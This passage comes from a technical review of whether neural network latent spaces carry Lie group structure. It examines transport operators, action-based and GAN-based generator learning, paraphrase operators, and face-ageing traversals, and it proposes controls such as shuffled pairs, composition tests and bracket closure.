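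So the network succeeds if the classes are far enough apart or the images within a class are close enough together. Both conditions concern nearby images, and the formula includes no benefit from the other class going through the same rotation. The formula predicted the errors of most of the networks tested, including ordinary finite-width ones.

One exception was a convolutional network that averages over the whole image. It had surprisingly low errors on missing rotations, although its design guarantees success only for shifts. The theory explained this network's errors less well. The theory also assumes that the measure of similarity stays fixed during training. Perin and Deny accept that networks whose features change substantially might learn symmetries, and note that networks trained with transformation operators in their latent space generalise to new classes to some extent.

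Gruver and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on rotated MNIST and got an error rate of 1.14%, close to the 0.68% of the best network with built-in rotational symmetry. But the training set contained every digit at all angles, so the result doesn't show that the transformer could apply what it learned to a new digit. LieGG has a similar weakness. It fits one generator to all the data, so it can miss a failure on one digit if the network handles the other nine well because it saw them rotated in training. A test of the equivariance claim should therefore estimate the transformation from some classes and check it on others that the network never saw transformed.

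## Fitting Lie group operators to a latent space

LieDetect and LieGG look for a group in existing points or networks. Other methods assume that a Lie group acts linearly on a latent space and learn its generators from data, often retraining the network until the generators fit. These methods have produced some of the clearest examples of group structure in a latent space, but it is harder to tell whether the structure was there before they were applied.

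### Transport operators

Culpepper and Olshausen introduced transport operators in 2009 for images. Connor and Rozell (2019), in *Representing Closed Transformation Paths in Encoded Network Latent Space*, moved them into the latent space of an autoencoder, between the encoder that compresses an input and the decoder that reconstructs it. A pair of related inputs gives two latent points, z₀ and z₁, and the model is

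z₁ = exp(c₁Ψ₁ + … + c_MΨ_M) z₀ + noise.

As in Rao and Ruderman's model, all pairs share the same generators (here the transport operators Ψ), but each pair has its own amounts of movement (the coefficients c). For example, suppose the latent space is a plane and Ψ₁ is the generator of rotations. Two points 10° apart on a circle around the origin then have c₁ = 0.17 (10° in radians), two points 20° apart have c₁ = 0.35, and all other coefficients are zero.

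Training minimises

½‖z₁ − exp(Σ c_mΨ_m) z₀‖² + (γ/2) Σ‖Ψ_m‖² + ζ Σ|c_m|.

The term with ζ makes the coefficients sparse, so each pair uses only a few operators. Doubling an operator and halving its coefficient would lower this term without changing the transformation, so the term with γ penalises large operators. The γ term also shrinks any operator that no pair uses. Researchers can therefore start with too many operators and count those that have not shrunk away.

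Connor and Rozell trained in three phases:

1. They trained the autoencoder only to reconstruct its inputs.
2. They froze the autoencoder and, like Rao and Ruderman, alternated between finding the best coefficients for each pair in a batch and moving the operators a small step downhill.
3. They discarded the operators that had shrunk, then trained the encoder, the decoder and the remaining operators together.

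The third phase matters most for interpreting the results, because it moves the latent points to places where exponentials fit them better.

### Paths that close on themselves

As a simple check, Connor and Rozell placed points on two concentric circles, mapped them into 20 dimensions, and trained an autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space. They paired each point with one of its 20 nearest neighbours. Of the four operators they fitted, three shrank almost to zero and the fourth was a rotation. The error left after choosing the best coefficients also showed whether two points were on the same circle, while ordinary distance did no better than chance.

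They then used 50,000 MNIST digits, pairing each digit at some angle with the same digit turned 6° further. One operator out of ten came to dominate. To test it, they estimated its coefficient from two images 1° apart and applied the resulting transformation repeatedly. With the encoder frozen, the decoded digit turned by about 45° before its appearance changed significantly. After joint training, it turned through a full 360° with only small changes in appearance. Moving along a straight line in the latent space turned the digit a little and then changed its appearance, as did following a path on the spherical latent space of another autoencoder.

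The result was different for recordings of a person walking, which had 50 features per frame. The latent space had five dimensions, and the frames in each pair were five apart. Three of ten operators remained, and each produced a continuous walking cycle without joint training. On new recordings of the same person, Connor and Rozell estimated a transformation from two frames and extended it. The resulting path matched the real movement for several cycles, and most of its error came from a mismatch in speed. A straight line in the latent space soon levelled off at a meaningless value.

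The walking experiment suggests more strongly than the digit experiment does that ordinary training can produce an orbit, because its autoencoder was trained only to reconstruct. But it covers one person's walk, and a linear flow in five dimensions can combine two frequencies, which is enough to approximate many smooth loops.

### Learning operators without labelled transformations

In *Learning Identity-Preserving Transformations on Data Manifolds* (2021), Connor, Fallah and Rozell paired each image with one of its five nearest neighbours, as measured by the features of a classifier trained on photographs, whereas the digit pairs came with known angles. They fitted 40 operators to a 32-dimensional latent space of celebrity faces. Some operators changed hair colour, skin paleness or smiling in much the same way on different faces, as a separate classifier of facial attributes confirmed. An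 operator learned from some pairs could therefore transfer to other inputs.

The operators did not work equally well everywhere. One operator for digits curved the bottom of the stroke, which suited a 3, 5 or 6 but made a 1 look like an 8. Connor and colleagues therefore used class labels to train another network to set how far each operator could go at each point. They tested the operators by using them to create extra training images for a classifier that had only ten examples of each digit:

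| Extra training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.5% |
| Standard image distortions (modified RandAugment) | 87.9% |
| Transport operators, same range everywhere | 70.4% |
| Transport operators, range learned for each point | 93.6% |

Applying the operators with the same range everywhere gave worse results than not using them. The operators seem to have a consistent meaning only within limited regions, which is weaker than the equivariance claim.

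Several of the face operators traced nearly closed loops, although no training pair came from a cycle. One operator, applied to a woman's face, changed the hairline and produced similar men's faces whether it ran forwards or backwards. Connor and colleagues count the loops as an advantage, since straight paths run off to infinity. But the loops are little evidence about the structure of faces, because a point moved by exp(tΨ) either stays put, runs off to infinity in at least one direction, or circles in one or more planes and eventually returns close to its start. Any operator that moves faces but keeps them within a bounded region therefore produces nearly closed paths, whether or not the attribute it changes is cyclic.

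The choice of pairs also affected the operators. When Connor and colleagues chose neighbours by distance in the autoencoder's own latent space, several digit operators sent points to infinity. When they dropped the sparsity requirement for faces, the error on nearby pairs fell from 0.00102 to 0.00028, but longer paths decoded into worse images. A good fit to nearby pairs is therefore weak evidence of group structure.

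### When actions supply the group

When an agent moves an object, the action between two observations is known. In *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments*, Quessard, Barrett and Clements (2020) used this information to learn one matrix for each action. They built each matrix from rotations in coordinate planes, with adjustable angles. The network encoded an observation, multiplied the encoding by the matrices for the next few actions, and decoded the result. Training reduced the difference between the decoded result and what the agent observed.

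One environment was a ball on a 10 by 10 grid whose opposite edges were joined, similar to the grid world of Higgins and colleagues. With a penalty for rotating in more than one plane per action, the network learned the ideal solution for such a world, in which the up and down actions rotate one plane by 36° in opposite directions and the left and right actions do the same in a perpendicular plane. The latent points formed a torus, which autoencoders trained on the images alone did not produce.

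Quessard and colleagues then replaced each picture with a list of 100 zeros and ones, in which a single 1 marked the ball's position. Any two lists were equally different, so the observations contained no information about the grid. The autoencoders trained on observations alone found no structure, but the method that also used actions recovered the torus again, so the group structure in this experiment came entirely from the actions.

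Keurti, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Homomorphism Autoencoder*, removed the restriction to rotations. A network turned each action signal g into a matrix φ(g), and exp(φ(g)) acted on the latent space. They first scrambled the signals with a fixed random network to hide how the actions combine. They trained on sequences of two actions because one-step prediction allows a trivial solution. They proved that, under certain conditions, minimising the two-step prediction error together with the reconstruction error gives matrices that multiply the way the actions combine.

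When the images showed three shapes moving on a grid whose opposite edges are joined, the latent points formed three separate tori, one per shape, and the same matrices moved points along all three. For images of a rabbit rotating in three dimensions, the matrices split into blocks of sizes 3 and 5. The size 3 block alone could not have distinguished all the rabbit's orientations, which form a three-dimensional set, because rotating a single vector traces only a two-dimensional sphere.

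The rabbit network had seen only turns of less than 30° about each axis, but its generators produced full circles. Its error also stayed low over 128 steps, while the error of a network without group structure grew. This directly tests composition and shows that building a group into a network helps it predict, but a network trained without that constraint might have no such group.

Latent LieGAN, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns generators A_m without pairs or actions. It encodes a data point, multiplies the result by exp(Σ c_mA_m) with random coefficients c_m, and decodes the product. A second network learns to distinguish the transformed data from the original data. Training adjusts the encoder, decoder and generators until the second network can't tell the two apart, because a symmetry of a dataset leaves its distribution unchanged. In the original coordinates, the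 transformation generated by a matrix A is decode(exp(tA) encode(x)), which can be highly nonlinear. For example, if the data lie on nested egg-shaped loops, the encoder can map them to concentric circles. Rotating the latent space then moves each point around its own loop, which no single matrix could do in the original space.

### Imposed and found structure

Training an encoder to map egg-shaped curves to circles is useful for prediction, but it removes the difference that a test of the orbit claim is supposed to detect. Keurti and colleagues cite theorems showing that, under mild conditions on a group's action, there is always a latent space in which the group acts by matrices. A flexible enough encoder trained for this purpose can therefore make the orbit and equivariance claims true for a wide range of transformations. Its success shows that such a latent space can be learned, but it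 doesn't show that a network trained to reconstruct images or predict text would have one.

Training the encoder and operators together can also produce a perfect fit with useless features. If the encoder sends every input to the same point, the identity matrix fits perfectly. A decoder prevents this collapse because it can't reconstruct different inputs from the same point. In *Manifold Contrastive Learning with Variational Lie Group Operators*, Fallah, Helbling and colleagues (2023) trained an encoder without a decoder, bringing the features of two versions of an image together and pushing those of other images away. Adding operators raised accuracy on TinyImageNet from 39.7% to 42.8%, so the operator constraint is compatible with useful features. To help prevent collapse, they stopped the operator error from moving the target point z₁. When they removed this restriction from a simpler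 version of the method, its accuracy fell from 38.7% to 32.0%.

The most direct control is to fit the operators to a frozen encoder that was trained without them. This reduced the range of digit rotation in Connor and Rozell's experiment from 360° to about 45°. *MANGO* (Ancelin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison between an autoencoder trained jointly with operators for rotation and stroke thickness and an ordinary autoencoder with linear maps fitted to its latent points afterwards. The mean squared error on rotated digits was 0.027 with joint training and 0.072 without it. The ordinary autoencoder was slightly better at reconstructing untransformed digits, so its decoder did not cause the larger error. Most of the linear structure in these digit experiments therefore seems to come from joint training.

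A method that can express only matrix exponentials will return one even when the encoder is frozen. Its predictions should therefore be compared with those of an unconstrained map of equal size, such as a d by d matrix W, fitted to the same pairs and judged on new ones. If W predicts much better, the exponential form is wrong. If both predict one small step equally well, the result is uninformative, because every matrix close enough to the identity is the exponential of some real matrix. A map fitted to pairs of digits rotated 6° apart will usually have a generator for this reason alone. The researcher can also fit a small nonlinear network with the same number of parameters to test whether linearity is justified.

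Composing the fitted operators is a stricter test. Applying the 6° operator ten times should predict the activations at 60° for digits not used in the fit, about as well as a matrix fitted directly to 60° rotations. If coefficients vary from pair to pair, the coefficients for 0° to 10° and 10° to 20° should add up to the coefficient for 0° to 20°. The researcher should report the latent error at each angle, because a decoder can turn a poor latent prediction into a plausible image.

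Refitting the operators to shuffled pairs measures how much of the fit comes from the method's flexibility. Each starting point gets a partner from another pair, and the whole fit is repeated, including the choice of how many operators to keep. The shuffled partners should be about as far away as the real ones, or the comparison will mostly measure distance. This control matters most when there are many operators. At a typical point in the 32-dimensional latent space of faces, the velocities from 40 operators can span every direction, so without the sparsity penalty the operators could reach any nearby point, whether or not it is related to the starting point.

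If several operators remain, their brackets should also lie in their span. The transport operator objective does not require this, so a good fit with three operators does not imply a three-dimensional group. Connor and Rozell did not report the brackets of their three walking operators. In a five-dimensional latent space, a random matrix has on average 12% of its squared length in the span of three others, so a bracket's share would have to be far higher to be convincing. MANGO's operators meet this condition automatically because each acts on its own block of coordinates, so they commute and their brackets are zero.

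### Paraphrases as a group action

In *LAG-XAI*, Mazurets, Barmak and colleagues (2026) make the much broader claim that paraphrasing acts on a language model's embeddings as a continuous flow that nearly preserves distances. They used Sentence-BERT, which turns a sentence into 768 numbers, and scaled each embedding to length 1. They fitted one map, T(x) = Ax + t, to take a tweet's embedding to that of its paraphrase, using the paraphrases among 13,063 pairs of tweets. They then measured how well the similarity between T(x) and the second tweet's embedding separated paraphrases from other pairs. Their score, AUC, is the chance that a random paraphrase pair ranks above a random non-paraphrase pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

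| Control | Run? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | Yes | Sentence-BERT stayed unchanged |
| Held-out pairs | Yes | AUC of 0.771, against 0.950 on the training pairs |
| No transformation (A = I, t = 0) | Yes | AUC of 0.841 |
| Unconstrained map of equal size | No | – |
| Shuffled pairs | No | – |
| Composition | No | – |
| Closure under the bracket | No | – |

Freezing the encoder avoids the problem that affects joint training, but leaving the first tweet's embedding unchanged identified paraphrases better than applying T to it, which is evidence against the claim. Mazurets and colleagues interpret the two scores to mean that the operator captures about 80% of the model's ability above chance. A simpler interpretation is that T makes a working similarity measure worse.

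Three examples from a second set of tweets support this reading. In each, applying the operator T to the first tweet's embedding moves it further from the second tweet's embedding. In the pair described as an organic paraphrase, the embeddings are 42.08° apart, which is a distance of 0.72 between vectors of length 1, and T increases this distance to 0.96. In the other two examples, the distance rises from 0.24 to 1.10 and from 0.77 to 1.27.

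The evidence that paraphrasing preserves distances comes from a deformation index, the average amount by which A stretches or shrinks its principal directions. But the fitting procedure includes a penalty that pulls A towards a matrix that preserves distances exactly, and the index follows the strength of that penalty:

| Penalty weight | Deformation index |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01005 |
| 500 | 0.00235 |
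| 1,000 | 0.00121 |
| 5,000 | 0.00025 |

Multiplying the penalty by five divides the deformation by between four and five, because the penalty is much larger than the matrix of data it is added to. The embeddings have length 1, so that matrix's eigenvalues average at most 13,063/768, or about 17, and the chosen penalty adds 5,000 to each. The penalty therefore imposes the near-perfect preservation of distances, and a run without it would be needed to find out whether operators fitted to the data alone also preserve them.

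The fitted matrix A also cannot be reached by a continuous linear flow that starts at the identity. Its determinant is about −0.836, which Mazurets and colleagues interpret as a mirror reflection of logical roles. Such a flow reaches only matrices of the form exp(B), where B is real, and the determinant of exp(B) is e raised to the sum of B's diagonal entries, which is always positive. Adding the shift t does not change this.

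The negative determinant also contradicts the reported rotation angle of 27.84°, which Mazurets and colleagues call a geometric constant. Their formula gives that angle only if the diagonal entries of the rotation part of A sum to about 767.8. But a distance-preserving matrix with a negative determinant reverses at least one direction, so in 768 dimensions its diagonal entries sum to at most 766. Mazurets and colleagues may have used a different formula from the one they printed.

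Testing composition would require a parameter that measures how far one sentence is from another, which T lacks. A first check would be to apply T twice. The result should be close to the identity, because the order of two paraphrases is arbitrary, so a map that takes each sentence to its paraphrase should also take the paraphrase back. T also gives each sentence only one paraphrase, although a sentence can have many. Transport operators avoid this limit by letting the coefficients vary from pair to pair.

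Mazurets and colleagues also provide no matrix generators whose brackets could be checked. They treat the main directions of the differences between paired embeddings as approximate generators, but each direction generates a shift, and shifts always commute. These directions hardly affected A, because their weight in the fit was at most 1, against the penalty of 5,000.

They used the distance between T(x) and the second text to detect false answers from language models, and flagged 953 out of 1,000. They did not test correct answers from the same dataset, and their 10% false alarm rate comes from the tweets. In one of their examples, the true answer is "yes" and the false one is a full sentence about two Chinese districts. Embeddings of texts that differ so much in length and form are likely to be far apart even when both are true.

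## Age progression and other latent traversals as evidence

Ageing a face is the best-known latent traversal, and the idea that faces grow by a one-parameter transformation predates deep learning. Pittenger and Shaw (1975), in *Aging faces as viscal-elastic events*, treated growth as a transformation of the coordinates in which a face is drawn. They compared a shear and a strain as explanations of how people perceive relative age.

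In *A Statistical Analysis of the Cardioid Radial Growth Model* (2022), Kent, Mardia and colleagues trace the formula for the strain to a 1974 paper by Shaw and colleagues. The formula locates each point on the outline of the head by its distance from a fixed centre inside the skull and its angle θ from the vertical. Growth leaves θ unchanged and multiplies the distance by 1 − k cos θ. With k = 0.1, the top of the head (θ = 0°) moves in to 0.9 times its original distance and the bottom (θ = 180°) moves out to 1.1 times, so the jaw grows relative to the skull, as it does in children. In 1981, Todd and Mark changed the factor to 1 + k − k cos θ, which keeps the top of the head still.

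Neither formula gives a group. Applying the original strain twice with k = 0.1 multiplies distances by (1 − 0.1 cos θ)² = 1 − 0.2 cos θ + 0.01 cos² θ, which is not of the form 1 − k cos θ for any k. Kent and colleagues prefer the factor exp(t(a − b cos θ)). With this factor, growing for time s and then time t has the same effect as growing for time s + t, so the transformations form a one-parameter group. For landmarks at fixed angles, the group acts linearly on the list of distances, because each distance is multiplied by its own exponential factor.

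The two kinds of formula produce nearly the same heads. With k = 0.1, Todd and Mark's version moves the bottom of the head to 1.20 times its original distance from the centre, and the matching exponential version (a = b = 0.1, t = 1) moves it to 1.22 times. A viewer who found both sequences convincing could not tell which one came from a group. A convincing sequence also doesn't have to be biologically right. Under the exponential formula, the ratio of any two distances from the centre always rises or always falls, whereas in real heads the ratio of the upper jaw to the eye socket moves back towards its infant value in old age. Bookstein objected in 1981 to the fixed centre and the single parameter. Kent and colleagues give their own model two growth parameters (a and b) and note that experiments on perceived age don't need a fully accurate model of growth.

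### Ageing in a classifier's features

Forty years later, Gardner, Upchurch and colleagues (*Deep Manifold Traversal*, 2015) looked for a path towards old age in the activations of VGG-19, a network trained to classify 1.2 million photographs. They joined the activations of three layers into one vector, with 1.67 million entries for a 250 by 250 pixel photograph. The photographs came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, which has automatic scores for attributes such as "senior". They took the 2,000 faces with the lowest "senior" scores as young and the 2,000 with the highest as old.

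A classifier would have been a poor guide from young to old, because changes too small for people to see can reverse its answer. Gardner and colleagues instead compared the two distributions of points with the function

f(z) = (average of k(y, z) over young faces y) − (average of k(o, z) over old faces o),

where k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ) is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones. The function is positive where young faces are more common and negative where old ones are. For a face with activations z, they then looked for the change c that minimises

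f(z + c) + λ‖c‖²,

where c is a weighted sum of the activations of the young faces, the old faces and the face itself. Without the penalty on c, the point moved all the way to a typical old face and kept little of the original person. VGG-19 has no inverse, so they made the final picture by adjusting pixels until the network's activations matched z + c, with a further penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels.

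They aged eight faces, seven chosen at random and one (the actor Aaron Eckhart's) chosen in advance. The faces gained wrinkles, grey hair and bags under the eyes, while clothing and backgrounds hardly changed. To show that deep features were necessary, they also tried to age a photograph of Harrison Ford by running the same procedure directly on pixels and by blending the photograph with the average old face. Both results were clearly worse, but the comparison used only this photograph, and no independent raters judged any of the faces.

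Gardner and colleagues also made a second set of images by changing pixels slightly until a classifier's output changed. A classifier trained on VGG features labeled the people in both sets as old with high confidence, but only the faces from the traversal looked older. Evidence that a path ages a face should therefore not rely on a classifier whose output the path was built to change.

The procedure contains no group operator. Each face needs its own optimisation, and the amount of ageing depends on λ, which has no unit of time. The results give some support to the manifold claim, because they suggest that a short move towards old faces in VGG feature space still corresponds to a realistic picture. But when Gardner and colleagues moved a daytime view of a city towards night, windows lit up while the sky stayed blue. They suspect that VGG-19, which learned to recognise objects, treats the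 sky as background and doesn't represent it in these features.

*Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes* (2016) reports that linear interpolation between two sets of images in deep feature space is enough for a wide range of edits, such as adding facial hair. The method draws on a hypothesis of Bengio and colleagues that convolutional networks flatten the curved manifold of natural images. If the flattening were complete, adding the same vector in feature space might age any face.

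Duong, Luu and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Face Aging in Videos via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the same three layers but computed a separate vector for each face by subtracting the average features of the most similar young faces from those of the most similar old faces. They point out that ageing each frame of a video separately makes wrinkles differ between frames, and they trained their system to choose similar faces consistently from frame to frame. The vector in such a method depends on which faces are selected, and the selection can change when the head turns. The method therefore provides no evidence for a common vector, though one may still exist.

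### Straight and curved paths in face generators

A face generator such as StyleGAN2 turns a list of 512 numbers into a realistic face, so a researcher can decode every point on a path. Shen and colleagues' InterFaceGAN moves a latent point z to z + tn, on the assumption that a single straight direction n controls age. Alaluf, Patashnik and Cohen-Or (2021), in *Only a Matter of Style*, retrained it on StyleGAN2 and found that the faces changed hair colour and acquired glasses as they aged. They suggest that the glasses appear because older people in the training photographs are more likely to wear them.

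Alaluf and colleagues' method, SAM, takes a photograph and a target age and outputs 18 lists of 512 numbers for an image generator. A pretrained age estimator supplies the training signal. When they plotted the latent points for one face at many target ages, the points formed a curve, and the curves for five faces were similar but not identical. They chose the plotting plane to emphasise curvature, so the plot can't show how strongly the paths bend in the full space.

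A linear action can produce curved paths that differ between people. A generator A gives the point z the velocity Az, which depends on z, so a single matrix could produce all five curves. One could test this by fitting A to some people's paths and using it to predict the paths of others. However, the latent points have 9,216 coordinates, so an unrestricted A has about 85 million entries, far too many to determine from five paths.

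In *Identity-Preserving Aging and De-Aging of Faces in the StyleGAN Latent Space*, Luevano, Korshunov and Marcel (2025) returned to a straight direction, which they fitted by linear regression to the ages of 1,336 photographs, half of people under 18 and half of people over 25. They then moved 3,494 other faces forward and backward along it and estimated the apparent age of each result. The same latent step changed apparent age by different amounts across nine starting-age groups, and the response was least linear for the youngest and oldest.

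### From a smooth path to a group

All these paths make faces look steadily older. To conclude that a one-parameter group ages faces, one needs several further premises:

1. Ageing a face by s years and then by t years gives the same face as ageing it by s + t years.
2. Making a face t years younger undoes ageing it by t years.
3. The operation exists for every t.
4. The same operator works for every person.
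5. The operator changes the person's age but not who the person is.
6. Each face has exactly one older version at each later age.

Without such premises, a smooth path that doesn't cross itself is part of an orbit of some flow whatever the network has learned.

Steps along a straight path in latent space compose automatically, because (z + sn) + tn = z + (s + t)n. If n ages the face and a second direction m makes it smile, z + sn + tm is also the same point whichever edit comes first. Both facts follow from vector addition, so they hold even for random directions in an untrained generator. A test of composition therefore has to use the decoded faces and check whether the years of aging sum, so that a 10-year edit followed by a 5-year edit ages the face by 15 years.

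Steps along n add up in the latent space, but the resulting changes in apparent age need not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one step adds 20 years to a face that looks 30 and 8 years to a face that looks 50. A researcher who calls the step "ageing by 20 years" would expect two steps to take the first face to 70, but they take it only to 58.

One could try to repair this by replacing years with a different scale, on which 30, 50 and 58 are evenly spaced. Such a scale exists for any curve that always rises, so it is informative only if the same scale works for other people. If one step takes a second person from 30 to 42, no common scale exists, because one step after 30 would have to be both 42 and 50.

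Luevano and colleagues' measurements could provide a test. They fitted a separate curve of apparent age against latent distance for each starting group. If the rate of change in apparent age depended only on the current apparent age, these would all be pieces of one curve, shifted sideways. The curve for people who start at 30 would continue, after reaching 50, exactly like the curve for people who start at 50. Luevano and colleagues did not make this comparison because their aim was to choose the right step for a desired age. They found that step by solving the fitted curve for the starting and target ages, and used a straight line when there was no unique solution.

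Composition can also fail in the decoded pictures. A researcher can test this by decoding z + n, encoding the resulting picture, adding n again, decoding the result, and comparing that face with the one decoded from z + 2n. A perfect encoder would recover z + n exactly, so the test would again pass by arithmetic for any n. With a real encoder, passing is weak evidence for a group, but failing shows that the operation on latent points doesn't carry over to faces. For a method like SAM, which encodes the picture anew for each edit, one can compare a face aged directly from 30 to 70 with one aged first to 50 and then to 70.

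Photographs of real people provide a stricter test. If ageing is a translation in latent space, the difference between someone's encodings at 30 and 50 should equal the difference between their encodings at 50 and 70, and should also predict the change in other people. If ageing is a linear action, a matrix fitted to the first interval should predict the change over the second. The test would need several photographs at each age to average out pose, lighting and expression.

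### Round trips and the range of ages

In *Face Time Traveller*, Kar, Ghadiya and colleagues (2026) tested inverses more directly. They used a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps, to age a face and then return it to its original age, for example from 40 to 60 and back to 40. They compared the result with the original face using ArcFace, a face recognition network whose similarity score is 1 for identical features.

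The tests on FFHQ, a large photograph collection, changed faces under 40 to age 60 and back, and faces over 40 to age 20 and back. Another test used 15 photographs of five celebrities in three age ranges, which allowed comparisons with real photographs at the target age. The last column below gives the average error in apparent age from a separate experiment on FFHQ.

| Method | Round trip, FFHQ | Round trip, celebrities | Similarity to real photograph at target age | Age error, years |
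|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRFAE | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 21.84 |
| CUSP | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 16.40 |
| FADING | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 13.47 |
| Face Time Traveller | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 11.40 |

HRFAE did better than CUSP on the round trip even though it was much worse at reaching the target age. Kar and colleagues attribute its high identity ratings in a separate user study to how little it ages the face. A method that returned every photograph unchanged would score a perfect 1 on the round trip, so the score is informative only alongside the age reached before the return. The test should also measure apparent age after the return, because a face recogniser may give a high score to a face that came back looking ten years too old.

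Even the best FFHQ score, 0.69, doesn't show how far the inverse failed, because encoding and decoding a face can lower the similarity without any ageing. Subtracting that drop would isolate the effect of the round trip. A good round trip can also result from training for it. Alaluf and colleagues trained SAM to return each aged face to its original age and penalised differences from the original photograph.

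Ageing does not meet the requirement that Tₜ exist for every t, because a five-year-old has no face from 20 years earlier and nobody lives to 200. A local (or partial) action relaxes this requirement. For each point z, Tₜ(z) need exist only for t in some interval around zero, and Tₛ(Tₜ(z)) = Tₛ₊ₜ(z) must hold whenever the points along the way exist. For a face that looks 30, t might range from −25 to 50. A local action still has generators and brackets, because these depend only on small steps.

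Limiting the inference to a range of ages avoids the problems posed by the ends of the lifespan and by generators that can't draw very old faces. Uneven yearly steps within that range, different operators for different people, and multiple possible futures for one face remain problems. The limit also weakens the evidence from a single path, because a short piece of any smooth curve is almost straight and so nearly fits a translation, which means the evidence has to come from one operator that works for many faces.

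Luevano and colleagues measured one such range by testing how far they could age or de-age faces before a recogniser stopped matching more than a quarter of them to the originals. With the recogniser IResNet50, they could make children much older and elderly people much younger, but could make children only slightly younger and elderly people only slightly older. With EdgeFace-S, the ranges were wider in every group, and children's faces remained recognisable at apparent ages from 2 to 30. The limits therefore depend on the recogniser as well as the latent space. Restricting the edit to selected latent coordinates also widened the ranges.

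### One operator for many people

Luevano and colleagues used one latent direction for everyone but needed separate curves to convert distance along it into years. Alaluf and colleagues found that people's paths were similar but not identical, and Duong and colleagues computed a new vector for each face. None of these studies fitted an operator to some people's ageing paths and tested it on other people's, so they do not settle the equivariance claim.

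Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, give an argument that composition alone forces a single common direction. Let F(z) be the direction in which an edit moves the point z. If one step of size 2α must end at the same place as two steps of size α, then

z + 2αF(z) = z₁ + αF(z₁), where z₁ = z + αF(z).

Substituting for z₁ gives F(z₁) = F(z), which shows only that F is constant along each path. It doesn't support the paper's conclusion that F is the same for every starting point. For example, suppose each point in three-dimensional space moves horizontally in the direction (cos h, sin h, 0), where h is its height. Each point follows a straight line, and two successive steps are equivalent to one step of their combined length, but points at different heights can move in different directions. Similarly, each person could have their own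 straight ageing direction without violating composition. A direction common to everyone is a separate hypothesis, which only a comparison between people can test.

### Identity drift and multiple futures

Face-recognition scores alone cannot show whether an ageing operator has preserved identity, because real ageing also lowers them. Alaluf and colleagues collected 50 pairs of photographs of the same people at different ages and found an average ArcFace similarity of only 0.45. A synthetic face that scored 0.95 after 40 years of simulated ageing may therefore have changed too little. For this reason, Alaluf and colleagues trained their ageing model, SAM, with a penalty for lost similarity that shrank as the age change grew.

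In *DiverAge*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) built a reference for how much drift to expect with age. They sorted photographs into eight age groups and calculated the average similarity between photographs of the same person in each pair of groups. Similarity generally fell as the age gap widened, and it changed faster in childhood.

This table is close to a Gram matrix test on real ageing. If a distance-preserving action moved each person's recognition features at a constant rate in calendar years, similarity would depend only on the age gap. The features change faster in childhood, which is evidence against such a constant-rate action. Wide age groups can't explain the faster change, because the youngest groups cover the fewest years (0–5 and 6–15) and the oldest covers 30. Rescaling age so that childhood years count for more might make similarity depend only on the gap, but someone would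 have to fix the rescaling in advance and test it on new people. The table also averages over people and concerns recognition networks, whose training makes their features insensitive to much of what age changes, so it doesn't rule out an orbit in a generator's latent space.

Zou and colleagues used the table to correct their own diffusion model while it generated faces. At several steps, they compared the latent points for all eight ages and pushed together any pair that was less similar than the table predicted. The average similarity between the generated faces and the source was 0.053 without identity guidance and 0.450 with the full correction. The correction makes the resulting sequences follow the real pattern more closely, so their regularity is not evidence that the model had learned an ageing operator.

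A person can also age in more than one way. Smoking, sunlight and illness all affect a face, and a photograph taken at 20 doesn't show what will happen later. For the same person and target age, Zou and colleagues generated ten faces that differed mainly in wrinkles, skin texture and other local details. A group element sends each point to exactly one point, so no group action on photographs alone could produce all ten.

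Adding more variables makes the result unique again. For example, fixing the random noise in the diffusion model gives a single face for each input and target age. One could also use several generators, one for the passage of time and others for influences such as sun exposure. Kar and colleagues take a step toward this by having a vision-language model describe skin and environmental influences and adding the description to the prompt. But a path through the enlarged space represents one assumed life history, which the original photograph does not determine.

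The same problem affects inverses. Suppose a young face has two possible older versions, one with sun-damaged skin and one without. If de-ageing maps both to the same young face, no operation on that face can recover which older version it came from. De-ageing can be invertible if the latent point records the difference, but then two latent points decode to the same young face, and an exact group of ageing operators would have to act on a face's history as well as its appearance.

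### Edits that commute by construction

*Deep Curvilinear Editing* (Aoshima and Matsubara, 2022) studied whether the order of edits matters when changing several attributes of a face, such as age and expression. Straight-line edits always commute, but they can move a point away from realistic faces. Following vector fields instead lets edits bend with the data, but these edits don't commute in general, so making a person smile and then adding sunglasses may give a different picture from adding the sunglasses first.

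Their solution is to learn an invertible map f from the latent space to a second space with ordinary straight axes. To make edit k by an amount t, one maps z to the second space, moves along axis k, and maps back:

φₖᵗ(z) = f⁻¹(f(z) + teₖ),

where eₖ is a unit step along axis k. Making edit k and then edit l gives f⁻¹(f(z) + teₖ + seₗ), and so does the reverse order. The edits also compose and have inverses, so the real numbers under addition act along each axis, and the paths in the original latent space can still curve.

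Aoshima and Matsubara trained f by making a random edit and having another network predict, from the pictures before and after, which axis had changed and by how much. This encourages each axis to produce a recognisable change. They also kept the determinant of f's derivative matrix close to 1 to prevent extreme stretching. A determinant of 1 guarantees only that f preserves volumes, although they describe it as meaning that f preserves distances. A map that stretches one direction tenfold and shrinks another tenfold also has determinant 1.

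Edits defined by this formula commute for every invertible f, even one with random weights, so their commuting follows from the design and is not a discovery about the generator. Experiments are still needed to determine whether one axis changes only age, and by the same number of years for everyone.

Edits that don't commute can still belong to a low-dimensional Lie group. Suppose the x edit increases the coordinate x at speed 1, and the y edit increases y at a speed equal to x. Starting from (1, 0), one unit of the x edit followed by one unit of the y edit leads to (2, 2), while the reverse order leads to (2, 1). The bracket of the two edits is a plain shift in y, which commutes with both, and the three together generate a three-dimensional group. A researcher who finds that the order of age and smile edits matters should check whether their brackets close before rejecting a group.

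### Limits of the data, the labels and the decoder

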